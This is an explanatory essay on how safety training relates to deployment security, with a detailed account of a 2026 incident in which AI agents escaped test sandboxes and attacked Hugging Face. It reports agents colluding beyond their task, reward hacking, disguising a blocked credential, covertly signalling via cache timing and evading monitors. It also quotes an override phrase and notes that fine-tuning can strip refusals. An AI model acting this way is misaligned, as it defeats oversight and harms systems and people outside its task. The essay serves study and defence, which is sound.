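# Verifying an AI model's safety training, and what it should mean for deployment security

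## What safety training is, and which models run without it

Safety training is the part of an AI model's development that teaches the model to follow safety norms, such as refusing to help build a weapon or keeping to the task its operator assigned. The chatbots and coding assistants that companies sell have generally had it. The same companies also run models with less safety training, or none, mostly in-house for research and testing.

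People disagree about what this difference should mean for deployment security, the measures used to control and protect a running model. These include containment (limits on what the model can reach, such as a machine with no internet connection), protection against theft, control over who may use the model, and monitoring of what it does. "Deployment" here covers use inside the company as well as release to customers. Some people would put stricter security around models without safety training. Others would set security by how dangerous a model's abilities are, whatever its training. A third group would relax security for a safety-trained model only after someone has verified the training. To judge these positions, it helps to know which models are meant, because "a model without safety training" can refer to several quite different things.

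### Pretraining and post-training

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. After each error, the training process slightly adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or train it further. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most capable models, describes a model after pretraining as broadly capable but without built-in safety protocols, and liable to ignore instructions.

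Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining, and it shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good answers, including some refusals, and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, something scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from human raters, another AI model applying written principles, or an automatic check that the task is finished.

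Safety training is one part of this second stage, alongside training to follow instructions, use tools or keep working on a long problem. All of this training changes the same weights, so an inspector can't look for a separate safety component. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training methods change surface behaviour but leave the underlying capabilities intact. A model that refuses to write malicious software can typically still write it.

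### Five kinds of model

Suppose a user types "Write a program that breaks into my neighbour's router." The responses below are illustrations, since real models' responses vary with wording and context.

| Kind of model | How it comes about | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Pretraining only | Continues the text, perhaps as a forum thread in which other users reply |
| Helpful-only | Post-training to carry out requests, with no training to refuse harmful ones | Writes the program as well as it can |
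| Reduced-refusal | Training or settings that make the model refuse less in one field | Writes the program if the field is cybersecurity, but still refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent |
| Fully safety-trained | Post-training that includes safety training | Declines, and may offer to help secure the user's own router |
| Safety-trained, later altered | Further training by the developer, a customer or a thief | May decline as before or may comply, under the same name and documentation |

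Helpful-only models take deliberate work to build, and developers have practical reasons to make them. *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer who uses an AI model to grade answers against a new safety policy needs a grader with no fixed policy of its own. In the paper's example, the new policy treats information as harmless if it is easy to find on the web. A conventionally trained model still marked an answer about explosives as harmful, while the helpful-only model applied the policy as written.

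Ko and colleagues started from a small open base model and two public datasets. They removed the examples in which the approved answer was a refusal, then added pairs of answers in which the refusal was the losing one. The resulting model refused about 72% less often than a comparison model trained on the unprocessed datasets, with no loss of general ability. It had full post-training that discouraged refusal, rather than simply missing a stage of training.

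The other common use is capability testing, where a refusal would hide what the model can do. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes that researchers often use helpful-only variants in evaluations.

Developers can also give selected customers versions of a model that refuse fewer requests. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber for people who defend computer systems. In testing reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), it responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, responded to 1.5%. These percentages don't establish whether the difference lies in the weights or in a filter around them.

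The Frontier Model Forum warns that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo a model's safety training. Anyone who obtains the weights of a well-behaved model may therefore be able to create the situation in the fifth row of the table.

### Safety training and system safeguards

A developer can also add system safeguards, which sit outside the model's weights. Classifiers, which are usually smaller models, screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Monitors track what the model does with its tools. Identity checks limit who gets access. A developer can switch off most of these safeguards without changing the model.

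Users can't easily tell safety training and classifiers apart. If a classifier intercepts the router request, the user sees a refusal even when the model behind it is helpful-only. If the developer turns the classifier off for a fully safety-trained model, the model may still decline. "Guardrails off" can mean that either layer was removed, and the consequences differ. A developer can restore a classifier in minutes, at least in principle, but a model that never learned to refuse needs more training.

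Safety training has two aims that are easy to confuse. One is to make the model refuse harmful requests from users. The other is to make it keep appropriate goals when it works on its own. The Frontier Model Forum lists both. An agent is a model that uses tools to act in a series of steps, and it can fail at the second aim without failing at the first. For example, an agent asked to speed up a slow website might find an employee's password in a log file and use it to restart a database it had no permission to touch. The request was harmless, so the agent had no reason to refuse it.

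A model may learn to refuse harmful requests without learning to stay within its assigned task, or the reverse. "Helpful-only" describes how a model treats requests, so a helpful-only model could in principle keep strictly to its task, while a model that declines every question about weapons could still act outside its task. The two failures call for somewhat different protection. Missing refusals mainly raise the danger from people who misuse the model, which makes access control and protection of the weights more important. When a model doesn't reliably stay within its task, the danger comes from its own actions, and the main protections are containment and monitoring.

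### Was the training given, did it work, is it still there?

Asking whether a model has safety training involves three questions. Did the developer give the model the training? Did the training teach it to behave as intended in the situations it will meet? And is the effect still present in the model now running?

Whether a developer gave a model safety training, whether the training worked, and whether the tested model is the one in use are separate questions, and a yes to one doesn't settle the others. A developer can put a model through full safety training and find that it behaves well only in situations that resemble the training. A model can pass its tests and later lose the behaviour when a customer retrains it, or an operator can load a different version under the same name. Training records are evidence on the first question, behavioural tests on the second, and a check of the loaded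 weights on the third.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The best-documented case so far involves all of these distinctions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

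The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must break into a program through one specified vulnerability. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation and without direct internet access. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI counts 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has solved. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

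Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside a shared software service. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted clues about how the test's automated scorer worked, more than they wanted stolen answers. These findings are somewhat uncertain because the investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

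About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI describes the internal model as similar in scale to Sol. The company had trained it for capabilities including persistence and collaboration between several agents. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the model, and the company never intended to release it.

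A third model appeared on 19 July in a separate test. It found key material left behind by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identified it as an internal model from the same family as Astra, which was then OpenAI's next major release. OpenAI says the same, but adds that the two models had gone through different post-training, the stage at which a model acquires much of its behaviour, so a model's family name doesn't reliably show which safety training it has had.

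#### Which safeguards were off

The public descriptions of the models were ambiguous from the start. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes" and that it had run the test without its production classifiers. Transformer called the models "guardrail-free". By late August, the wording in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) was "reduced safeguards". A reader could reasonably conclude from any of these descriptions that OpenAI had removed the models' safety training.

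The detailed accounts mostly suggest otherwise. Wijk and colleagues say that GPT-5.6 Sol was not a helpful-only model and that OpenAI had intentionally turned off its cyber classifiers. As they understand it, the internal model was not helpful-only either, and OpenAI had not built it to demonstrate dangerous tendencies. In OpenAI's technical report, the missing items are the cyber safeguards, the system prompts (standing instructions that a product gives its model) and the automatic review of risky actions, all of which are outside the weights.

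One sentence in the same report makes this less clear. OpenAI writes that research workloads often lack production safeguards, such as "safety classifiers and model training", but does not say which training it means or whether the remark applies to the models in this incident. OpenAI can evidently supply models with either kind of safeguard relaxed. For their analysis, Wijk and colleagues received access to Sol without cyber classifiers and, separately, to a "rail-free version" of Sol.

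#### What the production safeguards would have caught

OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the incident. Its cyber classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the assigned task was itself high-risk hacking, so the classifiers would have flagged the test as well as the escape. OpenAI had turned them off for that reason.

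After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its baseline when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI also used records of the incident to test its auto-review system, in which a second model checks certain commands before they run, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. A monitor that reads models' written reasoning, in the form OpenAI has since deployed, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

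The company ran these tests itself, with hindsight. Wijk and colleagues' remit did not include judging the safeguards, but they thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. If the Codex result holds up, changing the prompt and software cut the behaviour a hundredfold without changing the weights. That result still depends partly on training, because a system prompt has little effect unless post-training has taught the model to follow one.

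#### What remains unknown about the models' training

OpenAI very probably gave Sol safety training, since it is a public product and not a helpful-only model. Nobody outside OpenAI can say much about the internal model's safety training. The description "not helpful-only" suggests that it had some training to refuse, but OpenAI's report doesn't describe that training, or any training to stay within an assigned task. OpenAI also redacted some of what Wijk and colleagues had written about how the company trained and used the model.

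There is better evidence on whether the training worked, and it is discouraging. The ExploitGym instructions told agents to use only the specified vulnerability. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical, but joined in anyway because they expected this to help the group's efforts and were inclined to help their "peers". The agents failed to stay within the task. Refusal training would have done little to prevent this, except perhaps by leading a model to turn down the hacking test altogether.

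Sol's small share of the agents does not prove that its safety training made it better behaved. Judging that would require knowing how many Sol agents were running and how long each could work.

OpenAI's review of its training runs suggests a partial cause. In one case, the model had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. During part of one training run that contributed to the internal model, the model probed systems outside its task increasingly often. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply during training. Post-training was therefore teaching the model to cross boundaries, even if it also included safety training. A record of a developer's safety training would not reveal this unless it also covered the rest of post-training.

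It is unclear whether Sol's safety training was fully present during the test. OpenAI writes that the Sol agents were "configured to run in evaluations" and differed from the GPT-5.6 that customers use. The simplest reading is that the weights were the same and only the setup around them changed. But "reduced cyber refusals" could also describe a separately trained version, and OpenAI has not published anything that would let an outsider check.

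Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on a scope that excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already described, in an earlier post, what investigating that question would require. Investigators would search the training data for similar episodes and, ideally, retrain models with parts of the data removed to see whether the behaviour goes away. In this case, the investigators could not even query the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

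## The case for stricter security on models without safety training

A developer protects a running model with several layers of security, and one of them is the model's own tendency to avoid harm. Without that layer, the others have to stop every harmful action the model attempts. This is the main argument for stricter security around models with no safety training, or only untested safety training.

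Suppose a model without safety training tries to leave its test environment once in every 100 tasks, a safety-trained model tries once in every 10,000, and containment stops 99 out of 100 attempts. Over 100,000 tasks, the model without safety training makes about 1,000 attempts and escapes about ten times. The safety-trained model makes about ten attempts and has roughly a one-in-ten chance of escaping. To make the first model as safe as the second, the developer would need containment that stops 9,999 out of 10,000 attempts.

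Real containment would probably do worse than this, because the attempts aren't independent. A model that keeps trying learns where the weak points are, and later models can use what it leaves behind, as happened at OpenAI in July. The calculation also makes the large assumption that the developer knows how often the trained model will try.

A model with no access to the internet or to company systems can't do much practical work, so a developer that applied the strictest rules to every model would lose most of the models' value. Varying security by model lets the developer reserve the tightest restrictions for the models it has least reason to trust.

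### Misuse by insiders and thieves

The other argument is that people could misuse these models. A malicious employee who wants help with a cyberattack can get it from a helpful-only model without first having to get past the refusals of a safety-trained one. Transformer lists people with privileged access to unrestricted models among the biggest worries about internal deployment, and adds that AI companies' weak cybersecurity could let outsiders gain access to the same models.

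OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* applies similar reasoning to adversarial distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs without permission. The new model can pick up the original's hacking skills without its safeguards, and then help with attacks that the original would have refused to assist. A helpful-only version has the same combination of skill and compliance, and it is inside the developer's own company.

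How much safety training helps prevent misuse depends on the attacker's access to the model. Refusals are a real but imperfect obstacle for an employee who can only send requests, since that employee can't retrain the model. A thief who has copied the weights can, and a few dozen examples may be enough to remove the refusals. The misuse argument therefore supports tight limits on who may query a helpful-only model, but it gives little reason to guard a safety-trained model's weights less carefully.

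The law leaves those limits largely to developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, require the developers they cover to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. According to Transformer, neither specifies what the description must contain. The largest developers also send California regular reports on internal risks, but the state doesn't publish them. A developer could meet these requirements without telling the public who may use a helpful-only model, or on which machines.

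If the argument is right, sensible rules would include a short list of approved users, a log of every session, and machines with no outside connection. Some experts would go further for any risky test. In *What went wrong*, Gold quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who suggested that companies might have to fly engineers to a data centre to plug in directly rather than run such tests in the cloud.

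### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out a working version of this approach. It divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI uses four layers of protection at every stage: model alignment (the model's own disposition to behave as intended), sandboxing (a form of containment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. How much it relies on each layer changes from stage to stage.

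| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Evidence needed to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments, with no live internet during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring | A written safety argument before reinforcement learning starts or continues |
| Internal deployment | The internet, Slack, code and company infrastructure | Alignment, system-level controls and monitoring | Tests of the model's behaviour and of whether monitors catch unsafe actions |
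| External deployment | Customers' computers and data, depending on the product | Alignment and system-level controls, including protection against misuse | Further safety tests, a review of alerts from internal use and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

Sandboxing should be stricter during training, when the developer can know less about the model. During reinforcement learning the weights keep changing, so a test result from last week describes a slightly different model. Once training ends, the developer can test a fixed set of weights. The model also needs more access by then, because an assistant that can't open the company's code is of little use to its programmers. Sandboxing therefore has to loosen, and the other layers of security have to compensate.

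### Training without the internet

The research stage has the strictest rules. OpenAI runs models in sandboxes with few privileges, puts the sandboxes inside virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It says the ban on live internet access reflects its judgement of the current state of alignment research, monitoring and the security of the internet.

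OpenAI reached this position in steps. After the Hugging Face incident, it reduced the connections through which models might get online but kept some for logging, metrics and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company then had AI agents attack its training environments. The agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service. On 20 September, a research model in training reached an outside chatbot by exploiting a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

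Models still need something like the web to learn to use it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the replacement, an "offline world" of stored pages that agents can browse without reaching a live site. The article also shows that isolation is hard. OpenAI's test agents broke out of virtual machines and found a way to signal to one another by altering data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and now checks for attempts to collaborate.

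Monitoring is for when isolation fails. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitors track everything frontier research models do, and that the system pauses the work and alerts security staff if a model reaches the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch that stops a model's output within 35 seconds, or if the switch itself breaks down. The 35 seconds start at the decision to intervene and don't include the time needed to notice the problem. An agent can do some damage in that time, though much less than in an attack that lasts days.

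### The September guidelines for reinforcement learning

OpenAI had published more detailed rules for part of the research stage in September. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it calls them initial guidelines and says it expects them to change. The rules apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover internal or external deployment.

Several of the rules aim to stop training from teaching bad behaviour. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends that developers use AI agents and manual review to clean their training tasks, so that models don't earn rewards by cheating, and adjust the scoring to penalise models that try. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model penalised for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and monitors that read the reasoning would then miss the cheating. Developers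 should also track how often models recognise a test, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.

Other rules concern containment and monitoring. Developers should use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach. They should store records of agents' activity in a form nobody can alter. If no one responds to a priority alert within a set time, the training run should pause automatically.

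*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the guidelines by 卜, reports that a colleague must write a dissenting assessment of each safety argument. It then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the run. After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause in the training, which Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover.

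### Does the arrangement reward a label?

One objection is that a model labelled "safety-trained" may still behave unsafely. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards around the models in the Hugging Face incident, but according to Wijk and colleagues neither was a helpful-only model, and both took part in the attack. A developer that relaxed containment for every model with some safety training would have relaxed it for GPT-5.6 Sol.

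Defenders of the staged approach can reply that a model advances on evidence of how it behaves, not merely because it has gone through the training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes where the evidence comes from. Fixed tests check for known failures, such as bypassing an explicit refusal of access or following unauthorised requests from other agents. Monitoring of real work finds failures nobody thought to test for, such as an agent turning off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. OpenAI also gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for rare failures, and the auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress.

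OpenAI acknowledges that these methods have weaknesses. Models may recognise the tests, and monitors can miss things. Safeguards that stop an action early, such as filters, also keep the developer from learning what the model would have done next.

The approach worked in a case from earlier in 2026, though only after a failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company gave a limited group of staff access, and its existing tests had not predicted what the model then did. In one task, the model was told to post some results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and published them on GitHub, because the benchmark's instructions said to. In another, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so it split the credential into two pieces, disguised them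 and rejoined them when the program ran.

OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task. It restored limited access after replaying some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The model had passed the review before internal use even though it wasn't ready. Because access was limited and monitored, OpenAI could reverse its decision, which is harder after a public release.

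The reply to the objection is good, but it changes the original claim. If a model advances based on its observed behaviour, then security depends on behaviour, and safety training matters mainly as a reason to expect good behaviour in untested situations.

The reply also doesn't cover helpful-only models. Such a model could pass every test of its own conduct and still help a malicious employee build a weapon, so these tests can't replace rules about who may use it.

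### How much evidence is enough

In its published criteria, OpenAI says much more about the kinds of evidence it wants than about the amount. At each stage, it asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. *How we measure alignment* gives no score that a model must reach. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that the company's largest planned training run would wait for "more evidence of alignment", but didn't specify how much. The internet ban will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and Engadget notes that OpenAI didn't describe those improvements.

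For example, OpenAI reports that the new safeguards for the long-running model caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, without giving a figure, and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. One missed action was an attempt to log in to other employees' machines for no good reason. Another was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill, but it timed out. A different reviewer might have called either of these serious.

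It is reasonable not to set a numerical pass mark. Nobody can test a model in every situation, and OpenAI warns that evidence which justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. A fixed mark could go out of date quickly, and developers might train towards it. But without one, the outcome depends heavily on who decides. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules.

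OpenAI has shown that it will hold a model back, having delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Its decision to release the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is harder to judge. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which reports that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both changes weaken the evidence that the later stages depend on. OpenAI released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet, which may well have made up for the weaker evidence. Outsiders can do little to check this, since even the assessors OpenAI invited in November have very narrow access, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't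 be enough* (2026).

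## The case for setting security by capability alone

A developer that relies on a model's good behaviour has to show that the behaviour is real. The alternative is to base security only on what the model can do and what it can reach. A model able to break into well-defended networks would then get the same protection whether it had full safety training or none.

One reason to set security by capability alone is that safety training is fragile. It can fail in situations the developer didn't foresee, and anyone who holds the weights can undo it. It is also harder to find out how a model is disposed to act than what it can do, so a developer that relaxes security because of a model's training is relying on what it knows less about.

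This argument is much stronger for protecting the weights against theft than for containing a running model, whose own tendencies affect what happens.

### Who holds this view

Hardly anyone seems to argue that security should be set by capability alone. The people who come closest work in software and computer security, and they blamed the escapes of summer 2026 on poor engineering. The software blogger Willison (2026) quotes the security specialist Thomas Ptacek, who thought that an openly available model from 2025 could have made the same kind of escape with the right hacking software around it. Ptacek thought the incident surprised only people who had assumed that OpenAI had better sandboxes. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome.

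Alderson, another software blogger, comes closest to stating a general principle. He writes that safety training and classifiers stop some bad requests but not all, whereas a fix for a known security flaw has to work every time. His example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. On a benchmark that an Anthropic employee cited as evidence of success, attackers given 15 tries against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2% of the time. Alderson puts that at about one success in 500 tries. The rate is closer to one in 740 if the tries are independent, but his point still holds. He compares it with an attack on a standard encryption method. That attack needed hundreds of millions of measurements, but it still led chip makers to change their hardware.

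Even Alderson doesn't say that developers should ignore safety training. His main practical demand is that they run hacking tests only on machines with no internet access. So the capability-only view is best read as a position built from these arguments, and the security critics might not agree with all of it.

### Stolen weights

Suppose a criminal group copies the weights of a safety-trained model that is good at finding flaws in software. The developer's classifiers, monitors and identity checks run on its own servers, so they don't protect the stolen copy. The group can train away the model's refusals, which leaves it with roughly what it would have had by stealing a helpful-only version. The developer can't recall the copy or block the user. The harm therefore depends on what the model can do after the group has altered it.

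If a developer guards the helpful-only weights closely but keeps the safety-trained weights on ordinary servers, a competent thief will steal the safety-trained weights and undo the safety training with a little retraining. The safety-trained version may well be harder to protect, because a developer serving millions of customers has to keep copies on many machines.

Safety training does help a little. It may slow down a thief who doesn't know how to retrain a model, and it may make a model less likely to leak its own weights by copying them to an outside computer. Neither benefit justifies lowering the defences against human thieves. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the TechRadar article mentions, sets out five levels of security against theft. These levels don't measure whether a sandbox will hold a hostile agent, so a developer could score well on one kind of protection and badly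 on the other.

### Ability is easier to demonstrate than disposition

A model's capability is easier to demonstrate than its good behavior, because breaking into a hardened test network once shows that the model can do it, while even a thousand tests in which it behaves well don't show that it will behave well in a situation nobody tried.

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem of testing a model to that of analysing malicious software that checks whether it is running on an analyst's machine. Such programs look for signs like a small hard drive or an odd number of processor cores, and do nothing harmful if they find them. A model could likewise behave well whenever it recognised a test. The paper also describes safety training as security added late to a system that wasn't designed for it, which leaves gaps. Users could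 sometimes get past the refusals of models from that period by writing a request in another language or a simple encoding. The phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" worked against OpenAI's models for 22 months, until July 2024.

Those tricks are old, but behaviour is still hard to predict. OpenAI's tests missed the failures of its long-running model in 2026. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), says models remain very difficult to understand. The year before, his research group published designs for software and hardware that would be harder to escape, and some people told him then that he was guarding against science fiction.

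Tests of ability have weaknesses too. A model may fail because it refused, had poor tools, or held back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full capability elicitation, which is testing designed not to underestimate a model, among the practices that developers' policies share. Williams-King and colleagues warn that even then a test in isolation isn't guaranteed to reveal everything. A developer can allow for this by tightening security before it is sure that a model has crossed a threshold.

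### Capability thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI set security for Astra by capability. Its Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

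On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level.

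The monitoring rule that OpenAI announced on 18 August is an even clearer case of security by capability. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of Astra that involves tools. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at each token (the small unit of text a model produces in one step). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

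As Help Net Security describes the rule, it would apply equally to a helpful-only version of Sol and the version customers use.

However, OpenAI's November policy relies more on alignment once a model leaves training and gets wider access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that research settings differ from those of released products partly because models in development may not have finished their safety training. In effect, capability sets the minimum protection, and evidence about behaviour helps decide how much access a model gets.

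Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of a deployment into the chance of a failure and the damage that a failure could do. It says that model training and other safeguards have steadily reduced the chance, while the possible damage grows as models become more capable and get more access. A strict capability-only rule would set security by the possible damage alone, but Anthropic also takes the lower chance of failure into account. Its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected outright a year earlier.

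### What triggers duties in law

Legislators have mostly used the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy for its capability. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also add a model below that threshold to the group on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

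California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework that includes how they secure the weights of unreleased models. New York's RAISE Act, as amended before taking effect, sets nearly the same thresholds for computation and revenue.

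None of these triggers depends on safety training. California's count includes the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so safety training moves a model very slightly closer to the threshold. Safety training can still help a developer meet its duties, since the developer can cite it as one of the ways it reduces risk.

The computation used to train a model is easy to measure and known before anyone tests the model, which makes it a convenient legal threshold. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because a more efficient developer can build a stronger model with less computation. This is partly why OpenAI keeps two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to match the legal requirements, depends on the statutory computing thresholds, while its *Preparedness Framework* doesn't.

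### The cost of strict security for every capable model

Strict security is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its August monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Help Net Security reports that the wider tightening of security also caused significant costs and research delays, and that many Astra workloads stayed paused while OpenAI moved them to safer environments.

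Tight limits also make a model less useful. By default, OpenAI's coding product, Codex, lets the model read most files on a user's computer. The company's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that programming tools depend on files outside the project folder, so a stricter rule would break many ordinary tasks. As a result, the model may be able to read passwords stored elsewhere on the machine. Network access is off by default, which prevents direct uploads of stolen data but also stops the model from downloading software it needs.

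Defenders of the capability view can answer that it doesn't demand the same strictness everywhere. A weak model needs little containment, and a strong one can have narrow access suited to each job. A model that organises photographs needs the photo folder and no network. *17,600 Actions*, published by Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, recommends separate permissions for reading and writing, and explicit approval for destructive actions. It warns against asking a person to approve everything, because people tire of it and stop paying attention.

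Narrow access needs careful design. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes an agent that handled gym bookings. Its permissions limited which part of the booking system it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on.

This answer works for short, well-defined jobs, but less well for an agent that has to spend days on a company's code, because nobody can list in advance everything it will need. The most capable models are also most valuable for such jobs, so a capability-only rule sacrifices the most benefit there. The rule would also weaken a developer's incentive to improve safety training, because better training would not increase a model's access.

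### Did containment fail, or did developers build it badly?

OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing alone can't restrain highly capable models. The security critics reply, with good evidence, that the sandboxes were poor.

Alderson describes a second group of OpenAI agents whose sandbox let them contact any address in the domain that Microsoft uses for cloud storage. The sandbox checked only the name of the address, and the agents could edit the file that matched names to servers on their machine, so they made up a storage address and pointed it at a server of their choice. This limit would probably score 1 on the sandbox scale described in the TechRadar article, where 0 means no enforcement and 1 means a limit that the program inside can route around.

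People failed as well. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool flagged agents that were scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the agents' improvised message board, then advised that the run didn't need to stop. For Alderson, this was the most important control, and it failed only when staff had to act on the alert.

Anthropic's incidents support the capability view for a different reason. Training a model to stay within its task gives limited protection when the developer has described the task wrongly. According to Willison's summary, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner.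 Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise, and one company became a target because its name matched a fictional one in the test. Disconnecting the test environment from the internet would have prevented the break-ins whatever Claude believed.

Even after OpenAI rebuilt its containment, its agents still found ways out of its virtual machines. Monitoring can limit the damage from such escapes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model got onto the internet on 20 September, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is better evidence that monitoring works than OpenAI's tests on records of the Hugging Face attack, because nobody knew in advance what the system would have to catch.

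### Green's answer

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assesses both sides of this dispute in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). One camp holds that AI companies just need better infrastructure. The other holds that no sandbox will stop a sufficiently intelligent agent, so developers have to make sure that agents don't want to do harm.

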